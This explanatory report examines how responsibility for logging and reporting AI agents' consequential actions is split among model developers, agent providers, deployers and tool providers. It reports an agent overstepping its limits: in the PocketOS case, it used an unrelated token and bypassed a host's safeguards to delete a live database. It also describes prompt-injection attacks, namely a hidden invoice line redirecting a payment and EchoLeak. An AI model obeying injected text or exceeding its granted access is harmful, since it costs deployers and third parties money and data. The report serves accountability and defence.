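# Who should log and report the consequential actions of AI agents when several companies are involved

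## How one agent's action involves several organisations

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. For example, a chatbot can explain an unpaid bill, while an agent can also open the bill, look up the supplier's bank details and pay it. Few companies that use agents build them from scratch. Typically one company trains the underlying model, another turns it into a product, and others run the databases, mailboxes and payment systems through which the product acts. When an action goes wrong, each of these companies may hold some of the evidence, and it is often unclear which of them, if any, must report it to a public authority.

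*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) names three features that distinguish agents from the generative AI they are built on. First, the user sets the goal, and the agent chooses the means and changes them as new information comes in. The paper calls the user's role goal autonomy and the agent's solution autonomy. Second, the agent can use software tools and recruit other AI systems. Third, it acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making a payment. Because the user did not choose the steps and may never have seen them, anyone who wants to know afterwards what happened needs a record.

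### The parties, and an invented case

An invented example, the invoice case, shows that one payment can involve several companies. A manufacturer buys an invoice agent from a software company. The agent runs on another company's model and pays bills through an outside payment service. An accounts clerk tells the agent to pay the week's invoices. One looks like the usual bill from a regular supplier, but someone has added a line of white text on the white page, with instructions to pay into a new bank account. The clerk cannot see the line, but the agent reads it and follows it, because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text and can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The agent copies the new account number into a payment request and attaches the manufacturer's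 valid credential. The payment service checks the credential, finds nothing wrong and sends 48,000 euros to the wrong account.

| Party | What it does | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying AI model and supplies it to others | The company whose model the agent runs on |
| Agent provider | Builds a model, instructions and tools into an agent and supplies it under its own name | The software company that sold the invoice agent |
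| Deployer | Uses the agent under its own authority | The manufacturer |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The accounts clerk |
| Tool provider | Runs a service the agent acts through | The payment service |
| Cloud host | Rents out the computers on which the model, the agent or a tool runs | The data-centre company behind the agent provider's product |
| Affected third party | Feels the effect of the action without having chosen to use the agent | The real supplier, still waiting for its money |

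The names for these organisations vary between documents. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts a model to a purpose, and "user" for the firm that puts the result to work. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the second firm, and the table follows the Act. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) presented its January framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance clearly allocates responsibilities between the organisations along the agent value chain. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update also distinguished platform providers from system providers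 or app developers.

One company can also hold several of these roles. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model developers and used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. OpenAI appears as a research lab, a supplier of models and the deployer of its own chatbot. Cen and colleagues prefer the term "network" to "line" because the same firm can be upstream of a partner in one relationship and downstream of it in another. Their map has gaps, since public documents leave out private deals and the search was densest around the big developers. It also records standing relationships between companies but doesn't show which of them took part in a particular payment.

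A company's role therefore depends on what it does in a given action. Suppose the manufacturer had built the invoice agent itself, on its own servers, using an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement). The manufacturer would then be the agent provider, deployer and cloud host, and the model developer would not be involved when the payment was made. A rule that gave a duty to "the model developer" would work quite differently here than in the original case.

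A real event from April 2026 involved a similar set of parties. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, was using a coding agent from the company Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express, in *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, quoted the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the live database and its backups with a single request. This took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and Crane had not known that it also allowed deletions. Railway was both the cloud host and the tool provider, and the affected third parties were the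 rental businesses that kept their reservations in PocketOS.

The companies' explanations differed mainly in emphasis. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because Railway let one call wipe a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. Mahmoud Abdelwahab pointed out on Railway's blog that the request carried a valid credential, so Railway's system treated it like any command from a person or a script. He added that Railway had already built safeguards, which the agent bypassed by using an older entry point. The two accounts are compatible, and each describes the part of the chain its author could see best.

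### Which actions count

Most of the steps an agent takes matter to nobody. A *consequential action* is a step that changes something outside the agent's own conversation and that either is hard to reverse or affects someone's money, rights, safety or data. The payment of 48,000 euros clearly qualifies. The next three cases are more ordinary and show where the boundary lies.

Drafting an email is not a consequential action, because the text stays in the conversation, or at most in a drafts folder, where the user can delete it before anyone else reads it.

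Sending the email meets the first condition because the message reaches someone else's mailbox. Whether it meets the second depends on what the message contains. Another email can correct a meeting moved by an hour, but it can't undo sending a customer list to a stranger or accepting a contract. The software performs the same operation each time, so a company that has to decide in advance what to record would probably have to record every email the agent sends and work out later which ones mattered.

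Deleting a live database qualifies as a consequential action. The PocketOS deletion is harder to judge as "costly to reverse", because PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* that Railway had restored the data and had broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. But by Crane's account, more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was rebuilding what it could by hand. It seems right to judge an action by the situation when it happened, because otherwise a lucky backup would make a serious event count as trivial. The deletion also affected other people's data, so it would qualify even if it had been easy to reverse.

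The agent's expectations also do not determine whether an action is consequential. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a test copy. If that had been correct and the copy had held only dummy data, the same command would not have been consequential.

The definition leaves out almost everything that explains such an event. Reading the doctored invoice changed nothing outside the conversation, and neither did opening the file that contained Railway's token, but nobody could understand the payment or the deletion without knowing about those steps. The definition identifies the events that someone should be able to account for, and a record that explains them has to include many steps that are harmless in themselves.

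### Logging, reporting and liability

A *log* is a record that one party's system makes automatically as events happen. A *report* is a notice about an event that someone sends to a public authority. *Liability* is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. In the invoice case, the payment service logs the transfer within moments, without anyone having to decide anything. A report requires a person to notice that the money went astray, judge that the event is serious enough to report and know which authority to write to. The manufacturer, the agent provider and the payment service may take months to settle liability under their contracts, perhaps in court.

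Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning on request, but that the account need not be true. The PocketOS agent's explanation, which headlines called a confession, may well be accurate. But the model wrote it after the event, so an investigator would want to check it against records that systems made at the time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often conflate responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must compensate for harm hides other useful parts of responsibility. One of these is accountability, in the sense of having to answer for what happened. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a *forum*, such as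 a regulator, a court or an oversight committee. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. Anyone who sets up such a relation has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

Cooper and colleagues add that the accountable actor need not be the one who directly caused the harm. A society may choose an actor because it can explain what happened, because of its position in a hierarchy, or because it can afford to pay compensation. It could therefore require the company that knows most about an event to report it without first deciding who was at fault. But even if the law separates reporting from fault, a company that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to log little detail and write cautious reports.

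According to Baker McKenzie, Singapore's updated framework includes logging and monitoring among the core components of an agent, along with access controls and human approvals. An agent could have all of these components without any authority ever learning what it did.

### Many hands and supply chains

Assigning responsibility was already difficult before AI agents existed. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers worsen the problem of *many hands*, where it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the argument at four levels. Inside a software company, no single person makes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate modules, often on top of other people's code. The finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable. Hardware can also fail,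 which makes it hard for investigators to tell whether a fault lies in the code or the machine.

Nissenbaum argued that the most visible cause of an accident often lies far from the decisions that made it possible. In the invoice case, the visible cause is a payment request. The decisions behind it may each have looked reasonable on their own. They include the agent provider's decision to pass invoice text straight to the model, the manufacturer's decision to let the agent pay without a human check, and the decisions the payment service made about what to verify and the model developer made in training.

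Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies the same analysis to a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. After those accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, which sets a precedent for addressing this kind of problem with new rules about who must inform a regulator.

Nissenbaum's problem of many hands has become harder since 1996, when those involved mostly built a software product and handed it over. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe how several organisations, linked by flows of data, contribute to an AI system's production, deployment, use and functionality. They call this an *algorithmic supply chain*. Each organisation keeps control of its own component and runs it as a service for the others. A single cloud company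 may appear at several points in the chain, for example by hosting both an AI service and the application that uses it.

Each actor in the chain has what Cobbe and colleagues call an *accountability horizon*, the point beyond which it cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but often nothing further. The chain may also differ each time it runs, since one service's output can determine which service receives data next, and the full chain may be clear only after the outcome. Cobbe and colleagues wrote before agents were in wide use. An agent that picks its own tools and recruits other agents should make the chain even harder to see, because some links then exist only for the length of a task.

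Companies that use a model can be unable to see some of the instructions that steer it. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, studied system prompts, the standing instructions that take priority over what a user types. The model developer writes one layer, companies further down the supply chain add their own, and most of them see only their own contribution. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The placement changed how the models described the groups and, in some tests, how they ranked them when allocating resources. An instruction that an agent's user has never seen can therefore change what the agent does.

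The horizon affects record-keeping. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a company that does not know whom it will have to answer to may not know what information to keep or in what form. Reed and colleagues describe a related problem for the firm at the end of the chain, which may be unaware of a risk because a supplier kept it confidential, because the supplier did not know of it either, or because it arises only when two suppliers' technologies interact.

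Often no entity has the power to control an algorithmic system. Most proposals for regulating algorithms nevertheless assume that one does, as a reviewer of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues observed in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Where no entity has control, some lawyers argue for strict liability, under which a company pays without proof of fault. This may well get a victim compensated, but it does not by itself produce a record of what happened or alert a regulator.

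Researchers differ in how hopeful they are about seeing further along the chain of companies. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through components from many makers as a technical challenge that people can address. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies and requiring AI services to check who their customers are, but they note that monitoring customers reveals only one or two steps of the chain, and they do not expect the problem to be easy to solve. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would have the law also recognise the suppliers' share of responsibility, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

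After the 48,000 euros have gone, the payment service has an exact record of the transfer and no particular reason to think it was wrong. The manufacturer will learn that something went wrong when the supplier asks for its money, but the text that misled the model may be in the agent provider's or the model developer's systems. This leaves open who should record an agent's consequential actions, who should report the harmful ones, and whether the same party must do both.

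## What each party can record

Each company in the invoice case can log only what passes through its own systems, and a record that exists on the day of the payment may be gone a month later.

### Following the payment

An agent is a model plus the software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the central part of that software the *harness*. The harness sends text to the model, turns the model's replies into actions and sends the results back as text. It can also hold an action until a person approves it.

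When the clerk types the request, the agent provider's software can record the clerk's words, the user account and the time. The software then assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the clerk's request, a list of tools and the text of the invoices, including the hidden white sentence that will misdirect the money. It sends this prompt to the model developer, so both companies can record that sentence.

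The model produces reasoning and then a reply that calls for a payment of 48,000 euros to the new account. The model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can record both in full, along with the exact model version. The agent provider gets the reply and as much of the reasoning as the developer chooses to return. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts reasoning as a separate type of record. A company that has kept every prompt, reply and action may still have no record of the reasoning.

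The harness turns the reply into a payment request, attaches the manufacturer's credential and sends it. Some facts are available only in the harness, such as calls that failed before they were sent, the reason for a retry, and whether the harness requested approval.

The payment service can record the request, the credential, the results of its checks and the transfer, but it never receives the invoice or the clerk's instruction. *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes the same pattern for an agent that emails a quarterly report. The chat log has the user's words but not the tool call, and the email provider's log has the recipient and the attachment but not the user's request.

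The manufacturer knows why it owed the money and what it had allowed the agent to do. These facts often don't appear in a technical log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a trace can list tool calls without the version of the policy that permitted them. Every technical step succeeded, so nobody can tell that this payment was wrong without the manufacturer's information.

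The cloud host may have a little evidence too. *FALC* (2026), a model of the traces that AI systems leave behind, notes that hosts typically keep usage and billing records. These might confirm when the agent ran, but not what it read.

The table below assumes that the agent provider runs the agent on rented servers and calls the model over the internet, and that nobody has deleted anything yet. "Only holder" marks information that no other party in the table has first-hand.

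| Information | Model developer | Agent provider | Deployer (manufacturer) | Tool provider (payment service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt, with the hidden sentence | Yes | Yes | The invoice file only | No |
| The model's full reasoning | Only holder, unless it returns the full text | What the developer returns | What the product displays | No |
| Training data and methods | Only holder | No | No | No |
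| Harness code and its change history, calls that failed before sending | No | Only holder | No | No |
| Approvals that the harness asked for | No | Yes | If the product shows them | No |
| Payment request, with amount and account | As the model's proposed action | Yes | If the product shows it | Yes |
| Results of the payment service's checks, and what happened to the transfer | No | The service's reply | Its bank statement | Only holder |
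| Who authorised the agent, and within what limits | No | Settings in the product | Yes | Permissions attached to the credential |
| The order behind the invoice, and the supplier's earlier bank details | No | No | Only holder | No |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) roughly divides logging between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. Developers should capture inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs and use them to spot problems.

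### What an investigator would need

To work out which of these records matter most, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, asked what could have caused an incident and what information would test each possibility. They borrowed from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that may run from a company's habits to one person's mistake. Their version has three kinds of cause.

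*System factors* come from how companies built the agent and stay the same wherever anyone uses it. They include training data and human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the surrounding software. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. In the invoice case, a system factor would be software that passes invisible text to the model.

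*Contextual factors* are specific to the task and its surroundings. Examples are a vague request, a tool with more permissions than the task needs, and a web page with malicious text. The doctored invoice is a contextual factor, and the payment credential may be another if it allowed payments to accounts the manufacturer had never used before.

*Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. These errors come last in the chain and arise from the other two kinds of cause. The invoice agent may have mistaken the white sentence for an instruction from its user, or it may have recognised that the sentence came from an outsider and paid anyway.

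System prompts, logs from the software's components and the system's documentation help identify system factors. User prompts, outside material such as web pages, and details of the tools help identify contextual factors. The settings and model access that an investigator would need to re-run the event help identify both kinds of factor, as well as cognitive errors. In the activity log, only the model's reasoning, its replies and actions, and their metadata (such as times and identifiers) help identify all three; the rest of the log doesn't help with cognitive errors. If the model developer and the agent provider have deleted this material, an investigator could still find the white text and the missing filter, but would struggle to explain why the model obeyed the text.

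Even a complete record of the reasoning would not establish why a model acted. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes as it works, like an explanation it gives afterwards, may not match the process that produced its action.

They recommend that companies include only some of this in incident reports to an authority and keep the rest to show investigators on request.

| | Put in the report | Keep, and share on request |
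|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact versions of the model and the agent, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and design documentation, change logs, and secure access for investigators who need to re-run the event |
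| Tools | What each tool is, its version, what it lets the agent do and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do, what came back, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The division seems sensible, since most reports will probably never lead to a full investigation. But the recommendations address developers and deployers, so the payment service would have no role of its own, even though the tool provider knows the most about much of what the last cell describes.

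One example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

Public information was enough for a partial diagnosis. The software around the model neither filtered the malicious input nor stopped the confidential output (system factors), and an attacker had placed a message in an inbox that Copilot could read (a contextual factor). The cognitive error was less clear, because Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the change logs for the defences to determine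 which happened and whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. Ezell and colleagues had none of these. EchoLeak shows what public advisories leave out, but investigators might not have been able to answer these questions even with the private logs.

Deliberate attacks may require additional records. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to extend the list for security incidents. They add what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, to whom it delegates work, and the messages agents exchange. An attacker can plant material in an agent's memory gradually, so the important entry may be much older than the harm. They warn that even a six-month retention period for logs, the minimum in EU law, may end before anyone recognises such an attack.

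### How records disappear

Model developers usually keep records for much less than six months. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that is still the common storage period in late 2026. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes within 30 days the text that business customers' software sends and receives, with similar exceptions.

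According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default keeps no conversation content from most of its models. For its most capable ones, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos 5 to 5.2, it requires 30-day retention. If automated safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years. Those systems look for serious misuse, so they probably wouldn't flag an ordinary-looking payment to a supplier.

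If the agent pays on the day the invoice arrives and the supplier allows 30 days for payment, the model developer may delete the prompt just as the supplier starts asking for its money.

Some customers have contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not store prompts or replies after answering a request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such contracts to customers they approve. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers (programs that check text for signs of misuse), but these would not show an investigator what the agent had read.

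These contracts became contentious in 2026. In June, Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero retention for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the new rule hard to accept.

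In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different approach. Automated checks look for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies. The difference narrowed in September, when Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced that eligible customers could keep the monitored text in their own cloud accounts and receive the alerts themselves.

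Under both designs, the company that has the contract with the model developer holds the record, and the developer no longer does. In the invoice case, that company is the agent provider, so the manufacturer would still have to ask a supplier for evidence about its own payment. The record may also be short-lived, because Anthropic's system analyses only a rolling window of traffic.

What is retained, and by whom, also depends on how a company buys the model and which outside tools the agent uses. If the agent provider uses one of Anthropic's strongest models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained text stays with the cloud host, so an investigator would need to request it from the host rather than from Anthropic. OpenAI warns that any data an agent sends to a third party's tool server is subject to that party's retention policy.

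Agents that run on a user's own machine leave records there. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent of this kind, saves session transcripts on the local disk. The transcripts include the conversation, reasoning traces and tool calls, and the paper judged them the richest evidence in the system. But the user can delete them and may have the only copy. OpenClaw also stores credentials for model providers, so it may send its prompts to a remote model, whose developer can log them.

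When an open-weight model runs on the same laptop, its developer cannot see even that someone used it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) looked for traces of three programs that run such models. It compared copies of the disk from before and after installation. It also captured the computer's working memory, which may hold prompts that were never written to disk. Those prompts are lost when someone switches the computer off. If a hosting company runs the open-weight model instead, it can keep the logs that the developer would have had if it ran the model itself.

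Chan, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, expects that some people who run their own agents will not bother to log them, and that self-monitoring will not stop those who intend harm. Chan suggests that tool providers could fill part of the gap. A bank, for instance, could require a digital signature that identifies the agent. In the invoice case, the payment service has a record of the transfer regardless of which model the agent runs on.

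### Objections to keeping everything

Detailed logs are a security risk because they can expose secrets. *Soei* (2026) examined the raw logs of 45 sessions in which agents worked on software. It found 1,326 records, spread across 16 of the sessions, with strings that looked like passwords or access tokens, and 208 of these were high-confidence matches. The agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and copied them into commands. Another agent could find a token in a carelessly kept log, as the PocketOS agent did in a different file.

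One response is to redact the data before storing it. *Soei* ran the same sessions through a filter first, and the log then contained no matches and took up a fifth of the space. But a filter can remove only what it recognises, and removing names may not be enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated.

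Chan worries more broadly that whoever collects records of what people's agents do could sell them or use them for surveillance. Chan suggests limiting detailed logging to high-stakes areas such as finance and law, or recording only that an agent used a certain tool. The second option would help the manufacturer little, because the record would show that the agent had called the payment service, which everyone already knows, but not the account number or the hidden text.

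Companies also have secrets to protect. The agent provider's standing instructions and software may be most of what it sells, and Ezell and colleagues add that confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from keeping or sharing certain logs. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving different readers different views of the same record. An auditor would see permissions and policy versions. The unpaid supplier might see only the action that affected it, the authority claimed for that action, the organisation responsible and a way to get the error corrected. This largely answers the objection to disclosing everything, but the full record still has to exist somewhere, so the objection to keeping everything remains.

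Tiered retention addresses that more directly. Ezell and colleagues would have companies store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts would get a longer period from the start. The invoice agent would get the longer period, but an agent that only summarises news would not. This seems the most practical of the replies because it concentrates the cost and privacy risk on the agents whose records are most likely to matter.

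*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that a log designed to expose tampering also resists legitimate deletion, so with longer retention, any personal data in it stays for years. Encryption offers limited protection because whoever has the key, usually the company under audit, can still read the data. The paper proposes deciding field by field what to log.

A company can also store a *hash* of the content instead of the content itself. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long text from its hash. *Mandato* (2026) uses hashes for sensitive values in an agent's log, so that a company can later disclose a value and prove that it is the original without having stored personal data in bulk.

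In the invoice case, the agent provider could keep only the hash of each invoice. If the manufacturer still had the file in its mailbox, an investigator could compute the hash again, confirm that this was the document the agent read, and find the white sentence in it. If everyone had deleted the file, the hash would be useless. Hashes also cannot reveal that an entry was never made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which a hash-protected log that an agent's software kept about itself exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them.

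### What agent products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examines the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Ten give detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six show a summary of their reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, which are the closest to the invoice agent, the documentation does not make clear whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

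These figures cover what companies had made public by the end of 2025. A company may log far more internally than it documents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. But a manufacturer choosing an invoice agent has to rely on much the same documentation, so it may not learn which records it can retrieve until something goes wrong.

Websites and other services often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. Seven of the 30 products publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check, while six use identifiers that resemble an ordinary Chrome browser's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request so that the recipient can verify where it came from. With most of the others, a tool provider might record an action in full without knowing that an agent took it.

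Shi and DiFranzo examined how well 63 public documents describe what happens after an action. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of the 63, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, two clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and one clearly showed a way for someone to contest it. They chose documents for their technical detail, so a typical product's documentation is probably less detailed.

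## How records are joined across organisations

The agent provider's log contains the hidden sentence from the doctored invoice, and the payment service's log contains the transfer of 48,000 euros, but neither log connects the two. An investigator needs a *joined record* to show that the sentence led to the transfer. In a joined record, the logs of several parties share enough information to trace an action from the instruction to its effect.

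### Joining the records of one payment

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how records could be joined across organisations. Each party logs its own part, and the logs share identifiers, so the design has no central observer watching the agent. The paper was published in May as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts have no official force, and this version was set to expire on 19 November 2026.

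The agent provider starts by giving an identifier, such as "agent-42", to the particular running copy of the invoice agent that served the clerk. The product's name is not enough because many customers may be running the agent at the same moment.

When the clerk types the request, the provider's software generates a request number, which engineers call a trace identifier. The software attaches this number to everything that follows from the request, including the prompt it sends to the model developer and the payment request. Each company copies the number into its own log and passes it on with any further calls. Each log entry also has its own number and the number of the entry for the action that led to it.

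With invented numbers and times, the joined record of the payment might look like this. All four entries have the request number R-7731.

| Entry | Caused by | Time | Logged by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-1 | | 09:14:02 | Agent provider | The clerk asks agent-42 to pay the week's invoices |
| MD-1 | AP-1 | 09:14:09 | Model developer | The model reads the doctored invoice and proposes a payment to the new account |
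| AP-2 | MD-1 | 09:14:10 | Agent provider | The harness sends the payment request |
| PS-1 | AP-2 | 09:14:11 | Payment service | The service accepts the credential and transfers 48,000 euros |

An investigator can start at the transfer and follow the second column back to the clerk's words.

The table shows which actions led to which, but not who had authority for the payment. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a *delegation record* for this, which lists the party that gave authority, the party that received it, the actions it covers and any limits, such as an expiry time. The manufacturer's record might show that the manufacturer allowed agent-42 to pay suppliers' invoices. If agent-42 then handed the payment to a second, specialised agent, it would create another delegation record with a narrower permission. Each party adds itself to the end of the delegation chain, and nobody may remove or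 reorder the earlier names.

Permissions can also change during a task, for instance when the clerk approves an unusually large payment. The draft has a separate *authorisation transition record* for such changes, so that an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. The draft's other two record types are *interaction records*, for prompts and approvals, and *action records*, for what the agent did to outside systems.

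The delegation record could change how people interpret the invoice case. If the manufacturer had authorised payments only to accounts it already knew, the agent exceeded its authority, and somebody should explain why the payment went through. If the manufacturer had authorised payments to any account, the agent acted within its authority, even though nobody wanted the payment.

The companies also have to agree on the time. If the payment service's clock were two seconds slow, its log would put the transfer at 09:14:09, before the request that caused it. Companies can reduce this problem by synchronising their clocks and recording times in the same time zone. The "caused by" numbers also preserve the order of events even when the clocks differ.

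### When the payment service does not receive the number

Suppose the payment service's interface has no field for a request number. The harness sends the amount, the account and the credential, and the service logs only those.

An investigator who starts from the agent provider's log can still search the payment service's log for 48,000 euros sent to that account at about 09:14. A single match would be fairly convincing. But if the harness resent a request that had timed out, or if the agent paid the same supplier several equal amounts, the investigator has to guess which request produced which transfer.

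Starting from the payment service's log is much harder. The log shows the manufacturer's credential, which the clerk, the accounting software and the agent may all use, so the service can't tell whether an agent was involved or which company supplied it. If a bank warns the service that the new account belongs to a fraudster, the service can alert the manufacturer but not the agent provider, whose other customers may have received the same doctored invoice.

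The agent provider can fix part of this problem by itself. Payment services normally return a transaction number, and the harness can log it next to R-7731. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a more formal version for software development. An agent begins work before the finished code change has an identifier, so its session log cannot name the change. Once the change exists, their system would create a signed statement that identifies it and lists the hash of the log from every session that contributed to it. An agent provider could produce a similar statement for each payment.

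Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, describe the design but do not report it in use. Their format requires a session number in every log, but the number of the session that started that one is optional. A company could therefore follow the format without recording which agent called which.

One proposal would add a checkpoint that refuses a code change if its record is missing or fails verification. A payment service could similarly refuse any agent's request without a request number. This would probably get agent providers to start sending the number sooner than guidance would. But the service would first have to recognise which requests come from agents, and if it acted alone, it might lose customers to a less strict competitor.

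Small failure rates at individual handoffs add up over a chain. If each handoff preserves the link with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of *n* handoffs stays intact with probability *p*ⁿ. In a longer version of the invoice case, the request number goes through four handoffs, from the manufacturer's accounting software to the invoice agent, then to a specialised payment agent, to the payment service and finally to a bank. If *p* is 0.9, the chain stays intact with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so roughly one payment in three has a gap in its record. For 95% of chains to stay intact, each handoff would have to preserve the link about 98.7% of the time.

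These values are assumed, and real handoffs will vary. A company whose software ignores the number will lose it every time, not one time in ten. The weakest handoff also limits the whole chain. If the payment service drops the number half the time, at most half of the chains can be complete. Finding the companies that drop the number therefore seems more useful than making small improvements everywhere.

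### Detecting later changes

A joined record is much less useful if one of the companies can change its part without the others knowing. For example, after the payment goes wrong, the agent provider might be tempted to add an approval that the clerk never gave.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank how well a log is protected, from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, someone can edit an entry and leave no trace. At level 1, the system accepts only additions, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. At level 3, the company signs the entries with a secret cryptographic key, and outsiders can check the signatures without relying on the company's own system.

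A company that controls both the log and the key could still rebuild the entire chain around a false entry. To prevent this, Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that companies register their consequential records with a *transparency log*, an append-only list that a separate organisation can run. The company gets a receipt for each record and cannot later deny that the record existed or change its contents. In the invoice case, the agent provider would register its record around the time of the payment, before it had a reason to falsify it. The draft also provides for *attestation*, which is evidence about which software produced a record and how that software was configured at the time.

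These methods protect a record from later changes but don't make it true. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature shows who produced a statement, but the statement may be false or incomplete, and someone may still delete it. Records that an agent can alter are weak evidence, and signing them late has limited value because a signature that a company adds in June cannot show that nobody altered the record in May.

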